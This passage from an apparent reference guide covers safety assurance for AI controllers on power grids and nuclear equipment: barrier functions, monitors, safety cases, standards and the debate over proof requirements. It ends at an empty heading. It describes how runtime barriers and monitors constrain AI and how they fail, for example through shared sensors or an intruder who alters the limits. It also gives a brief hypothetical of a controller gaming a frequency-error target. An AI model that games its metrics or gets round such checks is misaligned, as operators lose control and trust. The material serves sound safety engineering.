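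new charge = old charge + (power × time) ÷ capacity

Because of a fault, the AI requests charging at 6 MW. In five minutes that would add 0.5 MWh, or 5% of capacity, and take the battery to 93%. A fixed cap at the battery's 5 MW rating would not be enough, because the charge would still reach about 92.2%. The barrier has to take the present charge into account. The battery has room for only 2% of its 10 MWh capacity, or 0.2 MWh. Adding that much in five minutes requires 2.4 MW, so the barrier reduces the request to that level.

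The control barrier function gives the same answer. The room left, h, is 0.2 MWh, so with α set to 12 per hour, the fastest permitted charging rate is 12 × 0.2, or 2.4 MW. If the barrier repeats the calculation every four seconds, the permitted power falls as the battery fills, and the utility has to accept slow charging near the 90% limit. After five minutes of charging as fast as the barrier allows, the battery would be at about 89.3%, and it would never quite reach 90%.

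All of this assumes that the battery really is at 88%. If the reading may be off by one percentage point, the true charge could be 89%. That would leave room for only 0.1 MWh, so the barrier can allow no more than 1.2 MW. If the reading is actually three points too low, the battery is already at 91%, and even a barrier with a perfect proof will let it keep charging.

The guarantee therefore depends on the sensor. This is a concern for batteries because software usually estimates the charge from current and voltage, and small errors can add up. Before accepting the barrier, the utility should ask how large the error can get and how often someone has to recalibrate the reading. An interlock that cuts the power at a fixed cell voltage would provide a second limit that doesn't use the charge estimate.

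### What else can a monitor check?

The battery barrier checks the AI's output. Adelard's 2026 report calls this a behavior monitor and describes two other kinds of monitor, both harder to trust.

An environment monitor checks whether the AI is receiving the kind of input it was built for. It is easy to check that frequency is between 59 and 61 Hz. It is much harder to detect that today's grid is unlike anything in the training data, because the monitor would have to be based on the same data and would be about as hard to justify as the AI. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such monitors at present.

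A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the AI, such as a low confidence score. The AI itself usually produces that score, so the monitor and the AI can be wrong together. Adelard warns that engineers should not treat the score as a probability or use it to calculate reliability.

Adelard's design also distinguishes the region where the system is safe from the region where the AI is known to be effective, and normal operation should stay inside both. For the battery, the safe region might be any charge between 10% and 90%, and the effective region might be the mild weather in which the vendor tested the controller. In a cold snap, the barrier would still protect the cells, but the AI might choose poor times to charge.

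A utility can thus have a safe AI that isn't worth using. Adelard observes that a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe, so a nuclear operator must also show that the AI is better than a conventional alternative. Tighter limits simplify the safety argument, but they make this advantage harder to show because they take away some of the freedom that made the AI useful.

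The barrier also needs evidence that it is reliable. ONR and its Canadian and US counterparts (2024) want an independent system of "sufficient reliability" to manage any AI failure that would not be tolerable. Engineers can apply the usual methods of testing and proof to such a system if it is simple.

### From data centers to a reactor

Companies have used this arrangement on real equipment for years. In 2018, Google and its AI lab DeepMind announced that an AI was directly controlling the cooling in several of Google's data centers. An earlier version had only made recommendations. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read thousands of sensors and sent back settings intended to save energy. The local control system checked these settings against its own limits before applying them, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. Cooling is a fairly easy test because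 a building takes a while to overheat, which leaves time to correct mistakes.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 13, 2026) describes a recent example, an experiment on PUR-1, a small nuclear reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The experiment linked the reactor, high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud facility in Virginia in real time.

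The researchers first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with a digital control loop, a conventional system that corrects automatically. They then added a reinforcement learning model, a type of AI that learns by trial and error, running in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system sent instructions for moving an auxiliary control rod, which kept the power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations. Nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems stayed in full control throughout and could override its instructions.

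*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) seems to describe the same auxiliary rod. The rod is part of a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rig has its own controller, and the AI's commands go only to the rig. Measurements from the reactor leave through a one-way link. The rod contains indium foil and changes the nuclear reaction only slightly. This physical limit may do as much for safety as any software check, because it restricts the effect of even the worst command.

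Theos and colleagues also got noisy readings of the rod's position, and their ultrasonic sensor sometimes picked up reflections from nearby objects. They had to filter the readings and reposition the sensor. In other tests at Purdue, encrypted reactor data took about 390 milliseconds of a one-second operating cycle to reach the AI's software. A barrier next to the equipment avoids that delay.

PUR-1's low power limits what the experiment can show about larger reactors. Purdue University's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor* gives the reactor's maximum output as 10 kilowatts of heat, about as much as seven portable heaters. A large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts, or 300,000 times as much.

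The difference matters most after a shutdown, when nuclear fuel continues to give off heat. Shutting down is enough to make PUR-1 safe, but a power plant must then keep cooling its fuel. In a 2013 submission to the NRC, Purdue University calculated that one minute after PUR-1 shut down from 18 kilowatts, well above its normal maximum, its fuel would produce 493 watts. Spread over 190 fuel plates, that heat would not damage them even if the pool had lost its water. According to Purdue, PUR-1 has no engineered safety features, the industry's term for equipment such as emergency cooling. The same formula gives about 80 MW for a 3,000 MW reactor, which needs working pumps and cooling water to carry that heat away.

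The laboratory's announcement includes no performance figures and no instance of the safety systems having to override the AI. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can adjust a reactor while independent protection stays in place, but much weaker evidence of how well that protection would handle a bad command.

Purdue is also working on checks inside the AI system. In slides on a related project, Chatzidakis (2026) describes software that limits the available actions by rule, forecasts the result of each one with a neural network, and rejects any that it predicts would violate a safety constraint. This could reduce bad commands. But if the forecast is wrong, a dangerous action could pass the check, so the software can't replace the reactor's separate safety system.

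### Results on simulated grids

Most measured results for grids come from simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tested a barrier that simulated each proposed action one step ahead and blocked it if a line would overload. The stress test took a line out of service on a small grid and counted how many five-minute steps the grid survived, up to 200. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

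| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading, as a share of the limit | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| AI with barrier | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| AI that chose among high-level plans, with barrier | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The barrier tripled the survival time, from about 4 hours to 13, but it did not keep lines within their limits, probably because the outage itself caused overloads. Vetoing a harmful action doesn't relieve a line that is already overloaded, and the barrier usually replaced a vetoed action with no action at all. The best result came from combining the barrier with a better controller, whose actions it hardly ever had to veto.

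On a larger grid, the barrier made little difference. The AI survived all 200 steps without it, and the version with only a barrier had slightly higher line loadings even though the barrier vetoed an average of 18.8 actions per run. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the paper describes the barrier-only version as a trained AI in one place and as one that picks actions at random in another.

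*Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) presents a filter that enforces a fixed limit on the current from an inverter, the device that connects a battery or solar plant to the grid. The proof covers any main controller whose output doesn't jump when its measurements change slightly, so the current limit can be trusted without proving anything else about the controller. Many neural networks meet this condition.

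Frequency is harder to guarantee because it depends on the whole grid. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese first design an ideal filter that would keep frequency within set limits after a power plant fails, but it would need a central computer and information from across the grid, which they consider impractical. Their practical version runs separately at each inverter and uses only local measurements. This weakens the guarantee, because frequency may now cross its limits. They calculate how far, based on measurement errors, changes in demand and how quickly the filter responds.

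### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

A control barrier function works only if, in every condition inside the safe set, at least one available command satisfies the formula. For the battery's charge limit, that command is to stop charging. STEMS likewise looks for the safe action closest to the AI's choice. Its emergency actions include stopping battery charging and reducing power for heating and cooling.

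Stopping the battery can cause harm. If it is discharging to support the grid after a power plant fails, cutting it off protects its cells but worsens the shortage. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's filters have a related limit, because an inverter with no spare power can't supply more, whatever the filter calculates.

The neural-network relay is the hardest of the utility's four proposals to protect with a simple barrier, because neither tripping the line nor leaving it connected is always safe. A conventional relay could act as the fallback, but the utility would then have to explain what the neural network adds.

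Adelard expects this difficulty to be common, because companies tend to use AI for tasks that conventional software can't do. The fallback is then usually a person, who needs the time, information and practice to take over. A barrier that hands control to an operator two seconds before a power line overloads doesn't leave enough time to prevent the overload.

A conventional controller that can do the basic job can be a very good fallback. *A reinforcement learning approach to augment conventional PID* (2025) added a learned signal to a PID controller, the standard industrial feedback controller, to help nuclear plants follow changes in demand. The combination performed well when the learned signal disappeared and less well when it froze at one value. In both cases, the PID controller kept the system stable and eventually brought it back to a steady state.

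### Harm that a single check misses

Most barriers check one command at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up from many permitted commands. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters for self-driving vehicles mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions. A vehicle can avoid all of those and still use up the energy or time it needs to finish its trip.

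The battery controller could make the same mistake. Each discharge might be within the limits, yet the battery could be nearly empty at 5 p.m., just before the evening peak. Engineers can add a rule that at least 4 MWh must remain at that hour, but only if they think of it. Similarly, the switching assistant might open five breakers, one at a time, without overloading anything, but leave a town dependent on a single line. To prevent this, a barrier would have to check what failures the grid could still survive after each step, which takes a full grid simulation rather than simple arithmetic.

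The same problem arises across many sites. Suppose a hundred batteries like this one are all at 88% and run the same AI, which tells them all to charge. Each barrier correctly allows 2.4 MW, but together the batteries draw 240 MW, possibly when the grid is short of power.

A shared limit can prevent this. STEMS caps the total load of a group of buildings as well as the charge of each battery. Enforcing the total cap requires a network to measure the load and send instructions to every site, and that network can fail. Alternatively, each battery could stop charging whenever it measures a frequency that is too low. That needs no network, but a hundred batteries that all stop and restart at the same frequency could create a new swing, so engineers would need to stagger their settings.

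### When the barrier trips needlessly

The battery controller sends about 900 commands an hour. If the barrier wrongly blocked one in 1,000, it would do so about 22 times a day. These errors would cost the utility some revenue and might tempt staff to widen the limits or switch the barrier off. Any change to the limits should therefore need the same approval as a change to other safety equipment.

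Chattering is needless intervention in which control switches rapidly between the AI and the barrier. If the barrier takes over at 90% charge and returns control to the AI at 89.9%, the two could alternate every few seconds. Engineers can stop this by returning control only at a lower charge, such as 85%. The battery then spends longer under the simpler controller, which is probably a minor drawback for a battery but could be a major one for a plant that loses output whenever its fallback takes over.

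### When the AI and the barrier fail together

Barriers are attractive because an accident requires both the AI and the barrier to fail, and if those failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. Suppose that once every 100 days the AI sends a command that would overcharge the battery, and the barrier fails to stop one such command in 1,000. The battery would then overcharge about once every 100,000 days, or 270 years.

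Now suppose that one in 20 of the AI's bad commands results from a faulty charge reading that the barrier also uses. The barrier will let those commands through because the reading makes them look safe. The battery then overcharges about once every 2,000 days, or five and a half years, so the shared sensor has made the combination about 50 times less reliable.

This is a common-cause failure, the problem that worried nuclear engineers when plants replaced analog controls with software. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), shared design faults are common in components that learn from data, so a second copy of the AI would be a poor check. A check that uses different methods or different kinds of sensor is less likely to fail in the same way as the AI.

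For the battery, the barrier could measure cell voltage with its own sensor and run on its own small computer with a separate power supply. It should also stop the battery from charging if the sensor stops reporting. These measures protect better against accidents than against attacks. An intruder who can reach both computers over one network could send a harmful command and change the barrier's limits at the same time. Separate networks make this harder, and requiring a physical key on site to change the barrier's settings makes it harder still.

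People can also be a common cause of failure. If the same technician calibrates both sensors with the same faulty instrument, both will be wrong by the same amount. If the AI behaves well, a barrier may also go unused for years, and nobody would notice if it stopped working. To find out, a technician has to send the barrier a forbidden command every few months and check that the battery doesn't carry it out.

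## How is the evidence combined into a decision?

A utility may have test results, a proof, a barrier and written procedures, and still not know whether they justify connecting the AI. British nuclear companies answer this kind of question with a structured argument called a safety case. Grid companies generally don't have to write one, but doing so would let them see which evidence supports each claim and which claims have no support.

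### What a safety case contains

A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the battery never charges above 90%". *Evidence* is a test result, proof or record that bears on the claim. The *argument* explains why the evidence is good enough, and the *assumptions* are the conditions under which the argument holds. Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each one directly.

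Suppose the utility's main claim is that the hypothetical battery controller will not damage the battery or injure anyone at the site. Part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Approval lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command takes the charge above 90% | Mathematical proof about the barrier's code | The charge reading is accurate to one percentage point | Anyone changes the code or the limit |
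| The charge reading is accurate to one percentage point | Comparison with a reference instrument every six months | The sensor drifts no faster than it has so far | A comparison is late or finds a larger error |
| If the controller fails, someone will restore manual control within ten minutes | Written procedure, shift roster and times from unannounced drills | The operator on duty has practiced within the past year | A drill takes longer than ten minutes |

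The proof assumes an accurate reading, so a missed calibration undermines the first claim as well as the second. The proof is also no evidence that anyone will restore manual control, and only the procedure, the roster and the drills are relevant to that claim. The drill times are needed to show what staff did, because the procedure by itself shows only what the company wants them to do.

A reader should also check what the main claim leaves out. This one doesn't cover the grid, so the grid operator would want a separate claim about when the battery charges.

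ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a framework for AI with three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will meet them in the future. The first can be the hardest to support. Adelard point out that the training data in effect becomes the specification of a learned system. If engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably write conventional software instead.

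Approval can lapse if the claim about the future no longer holds. According to ONR, both planned upgrades and unplanned shifts in the data can invalidate earlier evidence. Not every change calls for a complete new assessment, so the company needs a way to judge how much a change matters. New wording on an operator's screen might need an hour's check, while retraining a neural network means repeating most of the tests.

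### AI in the functional-safety standards

IEC 61508, the standard that defines the safety integrity levels (SILs), discourages one use of AI but does not ban it. The software part of the current edition, from 2010, rates programming techniques for each level. One is "artificial intelligence – fault correction", in which AI helps a running system recover from faults. The standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, and rates it "not recommended" at SILs 2, 3 and 4. A developer who uses it anyway has to explain why and get the assessor's agreement. The entry fits the neural-network relay poorly, because the relay detects faults on a power line rather than in its own software. An assessor might still take the entry as a warning about AI in general.

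IEC is preparing a third edition of the standard that clarifies how its scope relates to AI. The British standards body BSI published a draft of the software part for comment. The draft refers to three "software technology classes" and includes Class I in its scope. IEC scheduled voting on another part to close on November 13, 2026.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) also sorts AI technology into classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows of a sufficient set of methods.

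TR 5469 also sorts AI by how people use it:

- **Level A:** the AI is part of a safety function while it operates. The neural-network relay belongs here.
- **Level B:** people use the AI only to develop a safety function, for example to write its code.
- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making it act more often. The battery controller probably belongs here.
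- **Level D:** the AI is outside the safety function, and engineers have separated the two well enough that it can't affect it.

The decision depends on the class and the level together. A Class III network would be very hard to justify at Level A, but at Level D the utility would mostly have to show that the separation works.

A relay manufacturer can't certify a product against TR 5469 because the document contains information rather than requirements, as the certification company Nemko explains in *ISO/IEC TR 5469*. The planned successor to TR 5469, TS 22440, should change that. The German standards body DIN lists Part 1 as requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a design tool. Part 2 is guidance, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period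 closed on April 11, 2026, so a utility deciding this winter can't count on having a finished specification.

### AMLAS in six steps

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. ONR held a session on it during its latest sandbox so that nuclear companies could learn from other industries. The six stages of AMLAS would apply to the hypothetical relay roughly as follows.

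1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the relay's job and surroundings, and decide which safety requirements fall to the neural network. If the line must be disconnected within 50 milliseconds and the breaker takes 30, the network has 20.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into measurable targets for performance and robustness. For example, the network may miss no more than one short circuit in 10,000, even when its measurements are off by 1%.
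3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain and check that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For this relay, it should include the weak fault currents that solar plants and batteries produce.
4. **Learning.** Developers train the network, test it as they go, and record why they chose its design.
5. **Verification.** Engineers test the finished network on data that the developers have not used, and may add formal verification.
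6. **Deployment.** They install the network in the real device, test the two together, and plan how to detect wrong outputs and broken assumptions during operation.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. AMLAS doesn't set the pass thresholds. It also assumes that someone has already worked out the safety requirements for the whole system. If they overlooked a hazard, the team could complete all six stages without finding it.

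### The robotic glovebox

A team working on robots for nuclear sites tried York's companion method for whole systems, SACE, on a glovebox for radioactive material. The team's case contributed to the 2023 British sandbox, which ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes as the first in nuclear regulation anywhere.

In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE*, Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024) started with a real glovebox containing two robot arms and with existing image-recognition software. They then added a hypothetical AI that would run the glovebox, identifying a radioactive sample and deciding how to cut, clean and pack it.

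ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, the project's final report, sets out a mock case that Adelard wrote for the sandbox. The case's top claim was that the system was acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. This rested on the same three claims about requirements that ONR used again in 2026. The case covered two ways of working: a person moving the arms while the AI pushed back against dangerous movements, and the robot working alone while a person supervised remotely.

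The sandbox mostly identified evidence that a real case would need, such as whether the glovebox could withstand the arms' full force, but Mulvana and colleagues did supply some hazard analysis. For each decision the robot would make, they compared the true state of the glovebox with the robot's possible estimates of that state. In one scenario, an arm carrying an object keeps moving when its own support frame is in the way. The collision could break the glovebox's seal, so the team required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame.

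The panel, which included regulators, nuclear companies and outside experts, asked whether the case could state a failure rate for the AI and concluded that it could not. Where a failure would have serious consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency recommend assuming that the AI will fail (a failure probability of 1) and showing that the rest of the system can handle the failure. For a robot working alone, the key change would be an enclosure strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault. The utility's battery interlock follows the same logic.

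The participants also questioned the handover to people. If the AI failed, the equipment should put itself in a safe state and give the operator time to decide. Small changes in lighting or aging motors could affect the AI's performance, so some tests that manufacturers normally do in the factory might have to take place on site. They recommended freezing the AI after training.

The participants left two issues unresolved. There may be a gap in good practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI once it is in service, and a robot that kept learning might conflict with existing guidance on plant modifications and operating instructions. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, so they do not amount to approval of the glovebox.

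Mulvana and colleagues had completed about 40% of their case when they wrote, and had narrowed it to four tasks. SACE gave them no method for confirming that they had considered every relevant condition, so they relied on peer review. They expected the AI work to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance. They found that simple preprogrammed behavior could easily replace many of the AI's decisions, which may be the most useful result for a utility still choosing its technology.

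Operators have since used remotely controlled robotic arms in two real gloveboxes at the Sellafield nuclear site, as AtkinsRéalis' *RrOBO* (2025) describes. The arms completed precise tasks without breaking containment. This is good evidence that the arms work, but not that an AI could direct them, because people were in control.

### One sequence for the four uses

The glovebox discussion suggests an order for the utility's own questions. The utility should first find out how much evidence it needs about the AI itself, because that evidence is the hardest to get. It can do this by asking how bad a failure would be, whether a person can check the output in time, and whether an independent barrier can contain the harm. It then asks what it must show about the AI.

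Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) supports this order. It rates an AI's risk by how much its failures would affect safety functions and how easily people or conventional monitors would detect them. If a failure would have a significant effect, the rating is medium when failures are easy to detect and high when they are not. If the effect would be minor, the rating is low or medium. The rating excludes how often the AI fails, because that may be too hard to estimate.

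The table applies the questions to the four hypothetical uses. It is this reference's own illustration, not a regulator's method.

| | Load-forecasting tool | Switching assistant | Battery controller | Neural-network relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How bad could a failure be?** | Too few plants running on an extreme day | Voltage on a line while a crew is working on it | Damaged cells; a frequency problem if many batteries share the AI | A short circuit continues, or a healthy line disconnects |
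| **Can a person check in time?** | Yes | Yes, if the operator works out the steps separately | Not each command | No |
| **Can an independent barrier contain it?** | Mostly, with reserves and a conventional forecast | Partly, with interlocks and the crew's own voltage test | Yes for overcharging; no for charging at the wrong time | Partly, with a conventional relay |
| **What must the utility show about the AI?** | Its errors on past extreme days | How often its drafts are wrong, and that it can't operate breakers | That it is useful, and how many batteries behave together | Its rates of missed faults and false trips, including on a changed grid |
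| **Who signs?** | Head of planning | Head of control-room operations | Head of grid operations | Chief protection engineer |
| **Who checks independently?** | A forecaster outside the project | A safety engineer and a line-crew representative | An outside engineer who tests the barrier | An outside protection laboratory |
| **What triggers a new review?** | Errors above a set level | A new model or switching procedure | A changed limit, a retrained model or more batteries | Retraining, or a large plant opening or closing nearby |
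| **Decision for now** | Use it | Use it as a second check on the operator | Connect one battery behind the barrier | Shadow operation only |

A barrier may cover only some of an AI's mistakes. One proposal in ONR's 2026 sandbox was to use AI to pick out certain items of nuclear waste. ONR report that the AI detected about 80% of these items, while the existing manual process sent nothing to the wrong place. A conventional gamma-ray detector would check the items the AI picked. If the detector checked only those, it could catch a wrong pick but not an item the AI had missed.

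The neural-network relay has a similar problem. The utility could install it beside a conventional relay and let either one disconnect the line. A short circuit would then continue only if both relays missed it, but the false trips would add up. If the conventional relay trips needlessly once in 20 years and the neural network once in 10, the line would disconnect needlessly about once every seven years. Requiring both relays to trip before the line disconnects would reduce false trips, but either relay could then block a necessary one. Adelard give a tripping function with a conventional backup as an example of AI that a wider system can keep within acceptable limits, but add that the function still needs some assurance because false trips cause outages.

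*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) would leave millisecond-scale stabilization of a grid to automation, provided that its design and safeguards ensure safety, but would require human approval for reconfiguring the network. This division suits the relay, which must act automatically, and the switching assistant, which needs human approval. The relay must be automatic because a short circuit happens too fast for a person to respond, but using a neural network for it needs a separate justification.

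When the AI does need its own evidence, the target may be modest. Another proposal in ONR's 2026 sandbox would use AI to inspect radiographs of welds. Its target was the current industry standard, which is to detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence. By the formula for failure-free trials, finding 29 out of 29 such defects would meet that target. Test images are hard to get, because good manufacturing makes real defects scarce.

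### Who signs, and who can say no?

The person who signs should be able to refuse the connection and pay for the missing evidence, and a shift operator can usually do neither. Adelard warn that companies often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone to blame for AI mistakes they may have had no realistic way to detect. The company can't hand the responsibility to the vendor either. ONR explain that in the British nuclear industry, a company may give suppliers some governance tasks but remains legally accountable. It therefore needs staff who understand how the AI can fail, and a contract that gives them the vendor's test evidence and notice of changes.

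An independent checker should not report to the manager whose project is waiting for approval. ONR expects several layers of checking, including self-assessment, independent oversight inside the company, and outside assessment. A utility might reasonably have only an internal reviewer check the load-forecasting tool but pay an outside laboratory to check the relay.

The utility should set the triggers for a new review before it connects anything, while nobody has a working system to defend. For the battery controller, one trigger should be the number of batteries. Moving the AI to another site should be another. ONR and the Environment Agency advise assuming that the old training data is inadequate for a new operation until someone shows otherwise.

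### Arguing towards the wanted answer

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually know which answer their employer wants. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On September 2, 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a recently completed safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and that they treated the case largely as paperwork to confirm this. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and missed the design flaws that led to the fire.

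A utility could easily make the same mistake. If it has already bought the battery controller and announced the savings, its engineers will find it easier to collect successful tests than to look for a week when the controller would have failed. The utility could then cite a year without incidents as a reason to skip the remaining work.

Defenders of safety cases reply that independent challenge can correct this bias. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that the company had approved the work without properly checking it. An independent adviser's approval is therefore weak evidence by itself. Advisers should have to record which documents they read, which tests they repeated and what they tried to break, and they should be able to stop the connection.

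The other part of the reply is to record doubts next to the claims they affect, because a small doubt can add more to the overall risk than the failure rate stated in the safety case. Suppose engineers are 95% sure of their argument that the relay misses only one short circuit in 10,000. If the argument is wrong, they think the relay might miss one in 100. The overall chance of a miss is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about one in 1,700. That is nearly six times the rate in the safety case, and most of it comes from the 5% doubt.

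If the doubt is about whether the simulator represents solar plants correctly, more tests of the same kind would hardly change that result. The engineers should instead compare the simulator with recordings of real faults near solar plants. The case should record who raised the doubt, what evidence would settle it and who is responsible for getting that evidence. If the utility connects the relay before the evidence is available, the person who signs should have to accept the doubt in writing.

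## Should technical proof be a condition of connection?

A rule requiring mathematical proof before an AI may control grid equipment would work for the hypothetical battery controller. It would exclude the neural-network relay, and also the switching assistant if its steps went straight to the breakers, because nobody can yet prove the properties that matter most for those two. Supporters of compulsory proof would probably say the rule is meant to exclude such systems. Others would limit AI to giving advice, set different requirements for different uses, or rely on general principles and existing law.

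### The case for requiring proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate that an AI is safe, and that testing alone can't do this. It calls for a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to check the AI against the specification and produces a result that other people can audit. For the battery, these could be the formula for its charge, the 90% limit and a solver.

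The guarantee can be a proved upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each part, and some common safeguards rank low. A plain-language rule interpreted by a black-box AI is at Level 2 on their 0-to-7 scale for specifications, and ad hoc testing is at Level 1 on their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above, which can calculate how much of the system's possible behavior it hasn't yet covered.

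They compare AI to early bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and failures fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory.

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) applies the argument to power grids. Engineers might test an AI on equipment failures in many kinds of weather and still miss a case where a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. Fixing each failure as it appears can create new ones. If an AI wrongly shuts down a power plant when demand is high, engineers might forbid shutdowns above a certain demand, and that rule could later block a necessary emergency shutdown. Dalrymple would instead require a proof that the AI's actions keep quantities such as voltage within set limits. A separate program would check the proof before anyone installed the AI, and operators would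 then monitor whether the real grid still matched the model used in the proof.

In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes the most explicit ban, which would outlaw artificial general intelligence unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds. His proposal concerns those systems rather than battery controllers.

### Does a proof cover the right thing?

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail. They had no proof about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still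 leave about 80% of that risk. Dickson also notes that structural engineers' models give estimates, not guarantees. This weakens the comparison with bridges, which became much safer without anyone proving that they couldn't fall down.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, would rather spend the time working directly through what could go wrong.

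The specification can also be wrong, as when it limits a battery's charge but doesn't address power shortages. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a subtler version of this problem, in which a measure that normally tracks safety stops doing so once an AI optimizes for it. For example, a controller required to keep the average frequency error low could meet the target with very small errors at night and large ones during the evening peak.

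*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense from within the group behind the proposal, argues that a model can be imprecise and still be right. It doesn't need to predict a machine's exact temperature if it can correctly establish that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The battery's allowance for sensor error works the same way, but it leaves some capacity unused.

The defense also recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with real measurements and switches to a backup controller if they diverge. A system with a guarantee still needs this monitor because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate.

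Dalrymple and colleagues show that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the battery's model is wrong at most once in a million commands and the system issues 900 commands an hour, the proved property has at least about a 98% chance of holding for a day, but the guaranteed minimum for a year is only 0.04%. The actual risk could be much smaller, since most errors in the model would do no harm, but the proof alone would establish almost nothing about a full year of operation.

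This is one reason to verify an AI for a short period and then renew the approval. Another option is to prove only that a backup controller could still recover the situation after the AI's next step or two. This approach is close to the barriers engineers already use.

The two sides disagree less about grids than about AI in general. The defense names electrical grids as a good fit for these methods because scientists understand them well, and it rules out chatbots because natural language is too open-ended to specify. Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof moves the problem, but that can be worth doing if the new problem is easier. The battery proof replaces a question about a neural network with one about a sensor, which a technician can answer. A proof for a whole grid, however, may depend on a model that nobody can fully check. A law requiring proof would have to specify the property to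 be proved and the range of conditions, because otherwise a proof of something unimportant could satisfy it.

A regulator would also need to know that the proof applies to the machine the utility installed. Dickson sees no straightforward way to establish this. The defense suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which could show that the approved software is running, but not that the sensor is wired correctly.

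### ARIA's change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded these ideas with £59 million through *Safeguarded AI*, a research program that originally aimed to show AI delivering economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

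PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes one of ARIA's energy projects. The researchers want AI to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, because dispatching them centrally would take too much computing and communication. They say grid operators haven't adopted this kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees. So far the project has mainly produced a method for coordinating many devices within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centers could help steady grid frequency by capping their processors' power. Both could be useful, but neither is a proved gatekeeper on a working grid.

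ARIA has since canceled its plan to pay a specialist team to develop certain AI skills. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who was then running the program, explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of those skills. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects will run to completion.

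Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, moves £18 million into tools for modeling and proof and makes cybersecurity the first application. The plan still lists energy dispatch and grid modeling as possible uses, but the program is due to end in late 2027.

The change doesn't show that proofs about grid control are impossible. The cybersecurity work might reach utilities sooner, since Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A regulator could reasonably require such a firewall if it worked. But the best argument for a broader requirement would be a live demonstration of AI controlling a grid under a mathematical guarantee, and that now looks further away.

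### Should AI only advise?

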